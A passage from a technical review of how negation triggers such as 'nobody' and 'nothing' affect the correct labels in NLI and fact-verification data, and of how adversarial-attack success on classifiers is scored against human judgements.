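The swap also assumes that readers demand as much certainty for one label as for the other. SNLI's instructions set the same standard for both, since captions must be definitely true or definitely false. But *Correcting Contradictions* (Kalouli, Real and de Paiva, 2017) quotes definitions from earlier work that require more certainty for contradiction. An entailed hypothesis is "most likely true", while contradictory sentences are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". Suppose a reader labels a hypothesis entailed if it has at least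 a 90% chance of being true, and contradictory if it has at most a 2% chance. A hypothesis with a 95% chance is then entailed, but its denial, at 5%, is neutral.

### Denying the premise

Negating the premise follows a different rule, and the original label alone does not determine the new one. For *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) took 500 pairs each from SNLI, MultiNLI and the older RTE benchmark. They added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and had annotators label the resulting pairs.

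Negating the premise of an entailment pair can change the correct label to either neutral or contradiction. In one SNLI pair, "Two people are working on computers" entails "Two people are near the computers". When the premise was negated, the annotators chose neutral, because people can be near computers without working on them. In a MultiNLI pair, a premise about a lot that had been vacant entails "The lot had been vacant". Negating that premise produced a contradiction.

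The difference is that the vacant-lot sentences mean nearly the same thing, while working on a computer is only one way of being near it. The three NLI labels don't record this difference, but the seven relations in *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) do. Natural logic works out inferences from the wording of sentences, without first translating them into formal logic. The table uses sentences made from the paper's word pairs and gives the label after each kind of negation, derived from the paper's rules for combining relations.

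| Relation | Premise and hypothesis | Label | Hypothesis negated | Premise negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | It is a couch / It is a sofa | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |
| Forward entailment | It is a crow / It is a bird | entailment | contradiction | neutral |
| Reverse entailment | He is European / He is French | neutral | neutral | contradiction |
| Negation | It is human / It is nonhuman | contradiction | entailment | entailment |
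| Alternation | It is a cat / It is a dog | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Cover | It is an animal / It is nonhuman | neutral | neutral | entailment |
| Independence | It is hungry / It is a hippo | neutral | neutral | neutral |

Negating the hypothesis turns each original label into a single new one. Negating the premise leaves two possible new labels if the original was entailment or contradiction, and three if it was neutral.

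The two rules agree when both sentences describe the same event. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) give an affirmative sentence the value +1 and a negated one −1, then multiply the two values. A product of +1 means the claim is true and −1 means it is false, whichever sentence is negated. They recovered 155 sets of four MultiNLI pairs whose labels follow this pattern. The four pairs in each set cover negation in neither sentence, in either one alone, and in both. In another 101 sets, all four labels were undetermined, as in the independence row.

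### Three readings of "nobody a man is outside"

"Nobody" is a pronoun and can be the subject of a sentence, but "a man is outside" already has a subject. A reader can repair the string in at least three ways:

- Noise: "nobody" is a slip, and the hypothesis is still "a man is outside".
- Denial: the word negates the sentence, so the hypothesis is "it is not the case that a man is outside".
- Replacement: "nobody" takes the place of "a man", so the hypothesis is "nobody is outside".

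The table applies each reading to hypotheses about the premise "A man is standing outside a shop", assuming the man is the only person in the scene.

| Hypothesis before the edit | Original label | Noise | Denial | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man is outside | entailment | entailment | contradiction | contradiction ("nobody is outside") |
| A tall man is standing | neutral | neutral | neutral | contradiction ("nobody is standing") |
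| A man is lying down | contradiction | contradiction | entailment | entailment ("nobody is lying down") |
| A woman is standing | contradiction | contradiction | entailment | contradiction ("nobody is standing") |

"A tall man is standing" is neutral only because the premise doesn't mention the man's height. Replacing "a tall man" with "nobody" removes the height and gives "nobody is standing", which is plainly false. Under this reading, the label depends only on the predicate. The pair is a contradiction if the premise implies that somebody does what the predicate describes, an entailment if it implies that nobody does, and neutral otherwise.

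Replacing the subject of a hypothesis with "nobody" turns some neutral pairs into contradictions and leaves others neutral, as two of the random SNLI examples in Bowman and colleagues' paper show. The caption "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" leaves open whether "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Replacing the subject removes the undecided detail, the fairy costume, and "nobody holds an umbrella" contradicts the caption. The other caption is "An older and younger man smiling", and the hypothesis is that two men are smiling and laughing at cats on the floor. "Nobody is smiling and laughing at the cats" is still neutral, because the undecided detail is in the predicate. Neutral pairs in which the crowd worker added a purpose or a cause will therefore mostly stay neutral.

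The seven relations confirm that replacement produces an alternative to the original sentence, not its negation. "A man is outside" and "nobody is outside" cannot both be true, but both are false if only a woman is outside. This relation is called alternation, and it also holds between "cat" and "dog". Combining each relation in the earlier table with alternation shows that an entailed pair always becomes a contradiction, a neutral pair stays neutral or becomes a contradiction, and a contradictory pair can end up with any of the three labels.

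This result applies only to hypotheses about people. SNLI's sample caption about two running dogs entails "There are animals outdoors", but it doesn't indicate whether any people are there. If a reader reads "nobody an animal is outdoors" as "nobody is outdoors", the pair is neutral.

### Scope, word by word

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. In an SNLI premise that Hossain and colleagues discuss, "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton", "no" applies only to the shirt, so the sentence still implies that a man is performing. They examined 100 SNLI pairs that contain a negation and found that the negation applied to the main predicate in only 53%.

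Even adding "not" to the main verb may not contradict the original sentence. "Some men are playing a sport" and "Some men are not playing a sport" can both be true, since they may be about different men. The sentence that contradicts the first is "No men are playing a sport".

Word order helps readers tell what a negative phrase at the start of a sentence negates. English normally puts the verb before the subject when the phrase negates the whole sentence. "With no coat was he warm" means that no coat kept him warm, while "With no coat, he was warm" means that he was warm without one. An attacker who puts "never" in front of a finished hypothesis doesn't move the verb, so the reader has to guess what "never" negates.

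The words also differ in what they can deny:

- "Not" comes closest to sentential negation. "Not a man is outside" is old-fashioned but grammatical English for "no man is outside". But a reader may also take "not" to apply to the noun alone, as in "not a man but a woman is outside".
- "Nobody" denies something of every person, which is usually more than denying the original sentence.
- "Nothing" does the same for things, and it is unclear whether a man counts as one. It fits some claims better than "nobody" does. Evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination refutes "nothing is a major tourist destination". "Nobody is a major tourist destination" is true, but only because people aren't destinations.
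- "None" stands for the members of a group that the text has already introduced. "None is a major tourist destination" leaves the reader asking "none of what?" If the group includes Cyprus, the evidence refutes the claim. If there is no group, the claim has no definite meaning to check.
- "Neither" needs exactly two candidates. "Neither man is outside" contradicts a caption about two men on a street, but has nothing to apply to if the caption mentions one.
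- "Never" denies a sentence at all times. "A man is never outside" contradicts a caption that puts a man outside. But a caption in which a man is standing cannot establish that he never lies down, so a contradictory pair may become neutral instead of an entailment. A reader who takes "never" to cover only the moment of the photo would still choose entailment.
- "Only" can turn an entailed pair neutral, as with the claim about Cyprus, but a hypothesis that was false before stays false.

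### The same-photograph convention

The half of the swap that turns contradiction into entailment often depends on SNLI's convention that both sentences describe one photo. A reader can apply this convention by taking "a man" to mean the man in the caption, or by assuming that the photo shows only one man, just as Bowman and colleagues note that workers could treat a dog in a caption as "very likely the only dog". The two approaches usually give the same label until someone adds a negation. If the premise is "a man is standing", both make "a man is lying down" a contradiction. But "no man is lying down" doesn't refer to any particular man, so the premise entails it only if the reader assumes that the photo shows one man. "The man is not lying down" avoids the problem because it still refers to the man in the caption.

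SICK, an older dataset built from captions, lacked this convention, and its annotators had no instructions about whether the people in two sentences were the same. Kalouli and colleagues found 611 of its roughly 9,840 pairs in which one sentence was labeled as contradicting the other but not the reverse, which is logically impossible. In one pair, one sentence describes a fearful little boy on a climbing wall and the other describes a fearful little boy on the ground. These sentences contradict each other only if they are about the same boy.

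Kalouli and colleagues point out that, without shared referents, only a blanket denial such as "there is no", "nobody" or "nothing" can contradict a sentence about "a man". So a premise that entails "a man is outside" contradicts "nobody is outside" whether or not the two sentences are assumed to share referents. The case for a changed label is therefore strongest for entailed pairs, provided readers do take the trigger as a denial or as a new subject.

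Assuming that two sentences always describe the same event also has odd results. Bowman and colleagues note that, under this assumption, a report of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today". The report would then entail the negated sentence, that the speaker did not have a sandwich.

### What human annotators have labelled

The closest human evidence comes from the grammatical negations that Hossain and colleagues wrote. Two annotators labelled each new pair, and a third person settled disagreements. The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.81 for SNLI and 0.72 for MultiNLI. The table gives the final labels.

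| Dataset | Negated sentence | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | hypothesis | 21.4% | 41.0% | 37.6% |
| SNLI | premise | 6.0% | 32.0% | 62.0% |
| SNLI | both | 22.2% | 8.0% | 69.8% |
| MultiNLI | hypothesis | 24.0% | 47.6% | 28.4% |
| MultiNLI | premise | 11.8% | 45.8% | 42.4% |
| MultiNLI | both | 38.6% | 14.4% | 47.0% |

SNLI's labels are about equally common and Hossain and colleagues chose the pairs at random, so if negating the hypothesis had swapped the labels perfectly, about a third of the pairs would have ended up with each label. Only 21.4% became entailments, so at most about two-thirds of the original contradictions can have swapped as the rule predicts. Contradictions made up 41.0%, more than the expected third. Adding "not" to the main verb doesn't always negate the whole sentence, and annotators may not always have assumed that both sentences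 described the same photo, but the published percentages don't show how much each of these contributed.

The rule holds better when a negation is removed. In the 100 SNLI pairs that already contained a negation, removing it left the label unchanged in 93% of neutral pairs but only 24% of contradictions. The negation was therefore necessary for the label in about 76% of the contradictions, close to Joshi and colleagues' estimate of 0.8.

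Neither result is about ungrammatical triggers. Hossain and colleagues call the words added in the attack by Wallace's group "label-preserving", which in effect adopts the noise reading, but they did not test this with readers. Verma and Agarwal report no human judgements of their attacked pairs either.

Kalouli and colleagues found ungrammatical sentences in SICK, such as "The black and white dog isn't running and there is no person standing behind". A reader could add "it" at the end or delete "behind", and the two repaired sentences can have different implications. Kalouli and colleagues assume that annotators repaired such sentences differently and so labeled them inconsistently. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

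None of these studies asked people to label a sentence with "nobody", "none" or "nothing" added to the front, so they don't show how many readers would choose each reading. There may also be no single correct label. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* that many recent studies have found human disagreement to be inherent in NLI. The pair about the fairy costume had three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction even before a word was added.

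### Rewrites with a definite label

An experimenter can avoid the ambiguity by writing a grammatical sentence in place of the prepended word. These are some options for "A man is outside":

| Rewrite | Correct label |
|---|---|
| It is not the case that a man is outside | entailment and contradiction swap; neutral stays |
| No man is outside | entailment and contradiction swap; neutral stays |
| Nobody is outside | contradiction if the original was entailed; otherwise check the predicate |
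| It is not the case that no man is outside | unchanged |
| A man is outside and false is not true | unchanged |

The last rewrite adds "false is not true", a phrase from an earlier test that Hossain and colleagues describe. The phrase is always true, so adding it cannot change the label. For SNLI, a hypothesis about "the man" is safer than one about "a man", because it refers to the same man before and after the negation is added.

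Some expressions that look like plain negation mean more than "not", so adding them does not always swap the supported and refuted labels. One is "refused to", which is among FEVER's cues for refuted claims. MacCartney and Manning class "he refused to fight" and "he fought" as alternatives, since a man who was never asked to fight did neither. Evidence that Aristotle never went to Athens supports "Aristotle did not visit Athens", but not "Aristotle refused to visit Athens". "Failed to" is closer to plain negation, and Doan and colleagues treat it that way, alongside "did not", "never" and "it is not the case that".

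Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" are also alternatives, because soup can be lukewarm, which is neither. *NatLogAttack* (2023), a natural-logic attack on NLI models, therefore treats antonyms separately from negation and writes its negated hypotheses with a list of negation words and phrases.

An especially useful test pairs "it is not the case that a man is outside" with "a man is outside and false is not true". Both contain "not", but if the premise entails that a man is outside, only the first should change the label.

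## How to score an attack that may change the label

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs whose prediction changes after the edit. It compares the new prediction with the old label, so when an edit changes the correct label and the model correctly predicts the new one, that still counts as a successful attack. Correcting for this requires people or another model to judge whether the edit changed the correct label.

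### Discounting an attack for its wrong labels

A year after releasing FEVER, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, proposed a score called potency:

Potency(*a*) = *c*ₐ · (1/|*S*|) · Σₛ [ 1 − *f*(*s*, *a*) ]

*S* is the set of systems under attack, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is system *s*'s score, from 0 to 1, on the claims altered by attack *a*. The correct rate, *c*ₐ, is the share of those claims that are grammatical, carry the right label and follow FEVER's guidelines. "Raw potency" is the average of 1 − *f*(*s*, *a*) over the systems in *S*, without adjusting for *c*ₐ.

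They attacked six fact-checking systems. One attack applied 61 handwritten rules. Another used SEARs, an existing method that searches for replacement rules (such as "film" for "movie") that change a model's answer. A third swapped in synonyms and translated the claim into another language and back. They estimated each correct rate by labelling about 100 claims.

| Attack | Raw potency | Correct rate | Potency |
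|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| None (unaltered claims) | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs, found on all development claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| SEARs, found on a sample | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
| SEARs, found on film reviews | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |
| Synonyms and translation | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

The synonym attack did the most damage before the correction but ranked last after it, well below the unaltered claims. With only about 100 labelled claims, its correct rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 43%, but at 43% it would still score below the unaltered claims.

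Of the 61 rules, 42 negate the claim, and Thorne and colleagues changed the label for these. "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is refuted, because D'Antoni only produced it. The rule inserts "not" and relabels the claim as supported, so a system that still answers "refuted" is wrong. Relabelling by rule can also produce wrong labels. One rule turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born", which makes a true claim false. But if the original claim names the wrong birthplace, the new claim is false too, so swapping the label would be a mistake.

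Potency multiplies two averages, the share of claims that are correct and the systems' average loss, without checking which claims the systems got wrong. In the synonym attack, 34% of the claims were correct and the average loss was 65.64%. The loss on correct claims could be anywhere from zero to 34% of the whole set. The published potency of 22.32% is right only if the systems failed equally often on correct and incorrect claims. Negation that flips a claim's meaning violates this assumption, because a good system is marked wrong exactly where the old label no longer holds.

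The "nobody" attack produces claims such as "Nobody a man is outside", which fail the requirement that claims be grammatical. Its correct rate is therefore zero, and so is its potency, whatever the classifier predicts. This is a sensible way to rank attacks, but it doesn't show whether the classifier made a mistake.

A companion score, resilience, averages a system's results over all attacks and gives more weight to those with high correct rates:

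Resilience(*s*) = Σₐ *c*ₐ *f*(*s*, *a*) / Σₐ *c*ₐ

A transformer-based system came first with 58.66%, ahead of NSMN with 51.09%, although NSMN had done better on ordinary claims. The transformer mostly answered "not enough info" to claims altered by the handwritten rules. Part of its resilience came from falling back on this answer, for which FEVER's scoring requires no evidence.

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which teams attacked one another's systems. The organisers checked every submitted claim instead of a sample, and found that between 64.71% and 84.81% of each qualifying team's claims were correct. They still used potency for the rankings, but excluded incorrect claims from the breakdown by type of attack. Scoring only the claims with correct labels avoids the averaging problem.

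### How many published attacks survive human readers

Most text attacks replace words with synonyms, which should change the meaning less than adding "nobody" does. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested two well-known synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Earlier studies had often asked people whether the original and altered texts were similar. Morris and colleagues thought this too lenient, since people may call two texts similar when they differ by only a few words. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

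They then tightened TextFooler's limits until people on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that the meaning was preserved. A replacement word needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, the new sentence needed a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original sentence, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. Against BERT, the attack's success rate fell from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI and from 95.1% to 14.8% on MultiNLI.

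Those figures come from a new search under stricter limits, so they are not the share of the old attacks that people accepted. The human judges also rated only reviews, and Morris and colleagues then applied the same limits to NLI. When they removed the limit on word similarity, success on SNLI rose from 7.2% to 69.8%, while removing the limit on sentence similarity raised it only to 31.2%. The result can't simply be extended to negation words, because the word limit compares a word with its replacement. An attacker who inserts "nobody" replaces nothing, so the limit that had the largest effect doesn't apply.

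Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured label changes directly. They had 378 people judge the sentiment of reviews, some unaltered and some altered by one of nine attacks. People disagreed with the original label for 28.14% of the altered texts, but also for 11.22% of the unaltered ones. The attacks therefore account for roughly 17 percentage points. Without the unaltered texts for comparison, they would have appeared to account for all 28. People gave the original label to 87.5% of the texts from the best attack, but to only 55.4% from each of the two worst, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

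Attacks may change NLI labels more easily than sentiment labels. In a human check for *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), three annotators agreed with the label on 85% of attacked film reviews but only 70% of attacked MultiNLI pairs. The paper attributes this gap to the words that a premise and its hypothesis often share, since changing them hides the connection between the sentences.

### AtomEval: a check on every rewrite

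Language models can now rewrite a whole claim, which gives an attacker far more ways to change its meaning. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic check for these rewrites. It covers claims that the evidence refutes and that the fact-checker correctly refuted before the attack. A rewrite is valid only if it still makes the same false statement.

A language model trained for the job first splits the original claim into "atoms", each with a subject, a relation, an object and a set of modifiers. The modifiers hold details that affect whether the statement is true, including negation, dates, places, quantities and words such as "only". "Aristotle did not visit Athens" would become Aristotle (subject), visit (relation) and Athens (object), with the negation as a modifier. A gate then tests whether the rewrite *C*′ preserves each atom *a* of the original claim *C*:

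Pres(*a*, *C*′) = 1 if some statement *p* in *C*′ passes both Entail(*p*, *h*(*a*)) and Cons(*a*, *p*), and 0 otherwise

*H*(*C*, *C*′) = the product of Pres(*a*, *C*′) over all atoms *a* of *C*

Here *h*(*a*) is the atom written out as a sentence. Entail is the verdict of an NLI model with *p* as premise and *h*(*a*) as hypothesis, and Cons is a set of explicit checks on dates, quantities, months and exclusivity. Because *H* is a product, losing one atom is enough to fail the rewrite. The validity-aware attack success rate (VASR) counts only rewrites that pass:

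VASR = (1/*N*) · Σᵢ **1**[ *FV*(*C*′ᵢ, *E*ᵢ) ≠ refuted ] · *H*(*C*ᵢ, *C*′ᵢ)

*FV* is the fact-checker's answer given the evidence *E*ᵢ, and **1**[…] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Without *H*, the formula is the ordinary attack success rate.

Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrite 400 refuted FEVER claims using five attack families: colloquial rewording, complex claims with several parts, mixing in other facts, omitting details, and adding unsupported details. They tested the resulting 4,000 rewrites on two fact-checkers, one based on Gemma-7B and one on BERT, which had correctly refuted 375 and 331 of the original claims. The table shows some of the results. The "similar only" column counts successful rewrites whose sentence similarity to the original claim was at least 0.65.

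| Attack | Rewriter | Gemma, success rate | Gemma, similar only | Gemma, VASR | BERT, success rate | BERT, VASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex claims | GPT-4.1 | 8.00% | 8.00% | 7.47% | 57.10% | 51.66% |
| Complex claims | Mistral-7B | 68.27% | 44.53% | 8.80% | 90.03% | 15.11% |
| Mixing facts | Mistral-7B | 37.07% | 16.27% | 4.27% | 58.61% | 14.20% |
| Omitting details | GPT-4.1 | 41.07% | 40.27% | 2.13% | 25.08% | 1.51% |
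| Omitting details | Mistral-7B | 78.40% | 32.00% | 0.27% | 49.85% | 0.00% |
| Adding details | GPT-4.1 | 2.93% | 2.93% | 2.93% | 11.18% | 11.18% |

The most extreme case is Mistral's omissions against Gemma, where the attack success rate is 78.40% (294 rewrites) and the VASR is 0.27% (one rewrite). GPT-4.1 produced a success of this kind when it rewrote the false claim "Danger UXB is a desk" as "Danger UXB is a television series", which is true. The fact-checker changed its answer, and the attack success rate counted that change as the fact-checker's failure.

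The drop to 0.27% is partly due to the attack's design, since the prompts for this family call for weakening or removing factual details. It is also weak evidence of the Gemma fact-checker's robustness, because VASR divides by all the claims the fact-checker originally got right. VASR can therefore be low either because the fact-checker resists valid rewrites or because the attacker produced hardly any. GPT-4.1's complex claims were a more serious test, and nearly all of their successes against BERT passed the gate.

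Two annotators checked 400 of the rewrites, and the gate's decisions matched theirs on 87.5%. The published precision and recall imply that the gate passed 210 rewrites, 40 of which the annotators judged invalid, and rejected 190, 10 of which they judged valid. Most of the gate's errors therefore let invalid rewrites through, so VASR may still be somewhat too high.

Cen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 repair 40 rewrites that had fooled a fact-checker but failed the gate. All 40 repaired versions passed the gate, but only nine still fooled the fact-checker, so most of the original attacks had worked because they changed the claim.

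### What these checks do with negation

A similarity filter is poorly suited to detecting changes in meaning caused by negation. Cao found that current embedding models gave sentences and their simple negations similarities between 0.6 and 1, so a cut-off of 0.65 would let almost all of them through. One of Cao's baselines was all-mpnet-base-v2, the model Cen and colleagues used for their similarity filter. Given a sentence, it picked a paraphrase over the negation 71.45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a harder three-option test that combined negation with antonyms, it scored 31.32%, slightly below chance.

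Raising the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. For the headline about polar bear DNA, a cut-off of 0.98 would reject both the paraphrase and the negation, and any cut-off low enough to admit the paraphrase would also admit the negation. Specialised training helps. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) fine-tuned a similarity model and a text-quality metric on automatically negated sentences, which made both far more sensitive to negation.

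An NLI model seems better suited to this check, because its task is to tell a statement from its denial. In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) tested whether automatic translation metrics score a paraphrase of a reference sentence above a near copy containing an error. For the reference "Emerging economies will remain weak", "Emerging markets will remain weak" should score higher than "Emerging economies won't remain weak". Metrics built on NLI models ranked the pair correctly more than 90% of the time on negation, better than most similarity metrics. But a model that gave a lower score to any sentence containing "not" would also pass whenever the error was an added negation, so the result doesn't rule out that the models were reacting to the word.

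*AtomEval*'s gate relies on its NLI model to handle negation, because its explicit checks cover dates, quantities, months and exclusivity but not negation. According to Laurer's model card, the NLI model, *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli*, was trained on MultiNLI, an NLI version of FEVER, and ANLI. Negation words mark contradictions in MultiNLI and refuted claims in FEVER. The gate may therefore have learned the same association as the fact-checkers it is meant to judge, and Cen and colleagues do not report its accuracy on negated claims separately.

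The effect of such a bias depends on which sentence contains the negation. The gate uses the rewrite as premise and the original claim as hypothesis. This is the right direction for refuted claims because if the rewrite implies the original and the evidence rules out the original, the evidence also rules out the rewrite. But when the original claim is negated, as in "Aristotle did not visit Athens", the "not" is in the hypothesis, and a biased gate might reject a faithful rewrite.

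For supported claims, which are the ones attacked with "nothing" and "none", the gate has to check entailment in the other direction. A rewrite can imply a supported claim and still add something the evidence doesn't support. The label is safe only if the original implies the rewrite, so the original must be the premise and the rewrite the hypothesis. This puts "nothing" in the hypothesis, where the cue is strongest. A gate that reacted to the word would mark the claim's meaning as changed, and the score would leave out every error the fact-checker made for the same reason.

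A large language model could replace the gate. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to grade models' answers to negated questions as pass, fail or uncertain, with a separate call for each criterion. Luna's grades closely tracked those of three human annotators. The "uncertain" option would be useful for "nobody a man is outside", but grading answers to well-formed questions is easier than deciding what an ungrammatical sentence means.

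### A worked example

In this invented example, a fact-checking model has correctly labelled 1,000 claims as supported, and an attacker puts "nothing" in front of each. Five people then label every edited claim against its evidence without seeing the original. They can also answer that the claim has no definite meaning. A claim gets a label if at least three of them choose it. Readers make sense of such strings in different ways, so the labels vary from claim to claim.

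| Label from readers | Claims | Predicted supported | Predicted refuted | Predicted not enough info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 | 20 | 220 | 10 |
| Refuted | 500 | 10 | 480 | 10 |
| Not enough info | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| No agreed label | 200 | 10 | 185 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 930 | 30 |

The fact-checker changed its answer on 960 claims, so the naive attack success rate is 96%. Those 960 changes divide as follows:

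- **Correct changes: 485.** The readers chose "refuted" for 480 of these claims and "not enough info" for five, and the fact-checker did the same.
- **Real errors: 285.** In 230 cases the label was still "supported". In the other 55 the label had changed, but the fact-checker moved to the wrong one.
- **Undecidable: 190.** The readers did not agree on a label.

The naive rate also leaves out ten errors in which the fact-checker still answered "supported" for a claim that readers now judged refuted. Including them gives 295 errors on the 800 claims with an agreed label, a corrected error rate of 36.9%. Over all 1,000 claims, the rate is between 29.5% and 49.5%, depending on how many of the undecidable answers we count as wrong.

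The next table compares this fact-checker with two others. The "perfect" one gives the readers' label wherever they agreed on one, and the same answers as before on the other 200 claims. The "constant" one always answers "refuted". Potency is calculated with a correct rate of 25%, the share of claims that kept their label, and ignores the grammar rule. VASR is calculated with the readers' labels instead of the gate.

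| Score | Fact-checker in the example | Perfect | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 96% | 74% | 100% |
| Potency | 24% | 18.5% | 25% |
| VASR | 23% | 0% | 25% |
| Error rate on agreed labels | 36.9% | 0% | 37.5% |

Potency is 18.5% for the perfect fact-checker, even though it made no mistakes. VASR is 0% for the same fact-checker, but it counts only errors on claims that kept their label, so it leaves out 65 of the 295 errors in the example. The error rate on agreed labels includes all 295.

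That rate barely distinguishes the fact-checker in the example from one that answers "refuted" to every claim. Most of the example fact-checker's 485 correct changes could come from answering "refuted" whenever "nothing" appears. The first table supports this explanation, since the fact-checker predicted "refuted" for 88% of the claims that readers still called supported and 96% of those they called refuted. Adding "nothing" to refuted claims as well would help tell the two apart, because readers who take the word as a denial would label many of those claims supported, and a fact-checker that always answers "refuted" would get every one of them wrong.

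## Whether trained classifiers compute negation or react to the word

A classifier that treated "nobody" as a denial of the whole hypothesis would swap entailment and contradiction and leave neutral pairs unchanged. One that had only learned to associate the word with "contradiction" would give that answer whatever the original label was. Both would turn entailment pairs into contradictions, so the best-known figures from the attack can't be used to distinguish them, but they would differ on neutral and contradiction pairs. The trigger experiments were run for another purpose, but their published figures allow a rough test.

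### A symmetry test on published figures

In the SNLI experiment by Wallace and colleagues, adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis raised the share of neutral pairs that the decomposable attention model labeled as contradictions from 8.61% to 91.54%. A model that treated the word as a denial would have labeled most of those pairs neutral.

Some of the new answers may be right, because replacing the subject with "nobody" can turn a neutral pair into a contradiction when the detail the premise leaves undecided was in the subject. But for the whole 83-point rise to consist of correct answers, this would have to happen in more than four in five neutral pairs, and crowd workers often put the undecided detail in the predicate.

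Contradiction pairs would be the best test, but the reported results of the trigger experiments don't show how "nobody" affects them, so the evidence is only indirect. If "nobody" had turned contradictions into entailments, accuracy on those pairs would have collapsed, and the search for damaging words should have found it. The most damaging word that Wallace and colleagues list for these pairs, "impress", left the same model with 63.79% accuracy. However, when they searched for words that push the model toward entailment, the results included "not", as would be expected if the model computes negation. They give no success rate for "not", though, and it is also in the 95th percentile of SNLI words for association with entailment, so word counts predict the same result.

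FEVER offers a second version of the test. If RoBERTa negated claims, negation words should be strong triggers from supported to refuted and from refuted to supported, and weak ones everywhere else. These are the top three words that Atanasova and colleagues found in each direction with the plain search:

| Direction | Negation words expected? | Top three triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Supported to refuted | yes | only, nothing, nobody |
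| Refuted to supported | yes | some, Sometimes, Some |
| Supported to not enough info | no | neither, none, Neither |
| Refuted to not enough info | no | recommended, Recommend, Supported |
| Not enough info to refuted | no | Only, nothing, nobody |
| Not enough info to supported | no | nothing, existed, area |

Negation words are missing from one of the two directions where they should appear, and they appear in three where they should not. The refuted-to-supported row is the strongest evidence. "Some" came first there although it lowered F1 only from 0.846 to 0.687, and a working denial would have lowered it much more. The other rows are weaker evidence because F1 doesn't show which label RoBERTa chose instead, and RoBERTa kept most of its "not enough info" answers when "nothing" came first.

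Neither model swaps labels the way a denial requires, and the older one reacts almost entirely to the word itself. The test can't show more than that because it uses ungrammatical strings, whose correct labels depend on the reader.

### A phrase that changes nothing

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, avoided the problem by adding a negation that cannot change the correct label. They first read 100 errors made by a strong MultiNLI model and attributed 13 to negation words. In one, the premise is that enthusiasm for a Broadway show is dwindling, and the hypothesis is that the show is "no longer enthusiastically attended". The correct label is entailment, but the model predicted contradiction.

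They then added "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. The phrase is always true, so the label stays the same. A second set serves as a control by adding "and true is true", a pointless phrase without "not".

*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) repeated the test on three transformers. All of these scores are now outdated, but the comparison between the columns is still useful.

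| Model | Unaltered | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six older models | 70.5% | 53.3% | 47.2% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% |

The older models lost about 23 points with the phrase containing "not", but they also lost 17 with the phrase that lacked it. Among the transformers, XLNet lost 11 more points with "not" than without it, RoBERTa five more and BERT four more. These extra losses can't all be attributed to "not", because the phrase containing it also adds the word "false".

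The direction of the errors is more surprising. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (2020) gives the usual rationale for the test, that "not" may confuse a model into predicting contradiction. Naik and colleagues looked for that and did not find it. False contradictions were no more common than on the unaltered pairs, while false "neutral" answers increased for every model. The transformers made a similar kind of mistake. According to Aspillaga and colleagues, the rate of entailment pairs mistaken for neutral was 93% for BERT and 91% for XLNet, while RoBERTa went the other way and mistook neutral pairs for entailment at a rate of 85%. (The paper doesn't say what these are percentages of. They can't be shares of all errors, because BERT's and XLNet's would then exceed the number of entailment pairs in the set.)

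This test is poor evidence that models react to negation words, though people often cite it as proof. It mostly shows that the models handle irrelevant text badly, and in odd ways. When Aspillaga and colleagues repeated "and true is true" up to five times in the hypothesis, XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points with the first copy, then recovered almost fully as more copies were added.

The labels are fairly reliable. Annotators agreed with the original label on 91% of the pairs they checked with "and true is true", but Naik and colleagues don't report agreement for the phrase with "not".

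### Negation in ordinary sentences

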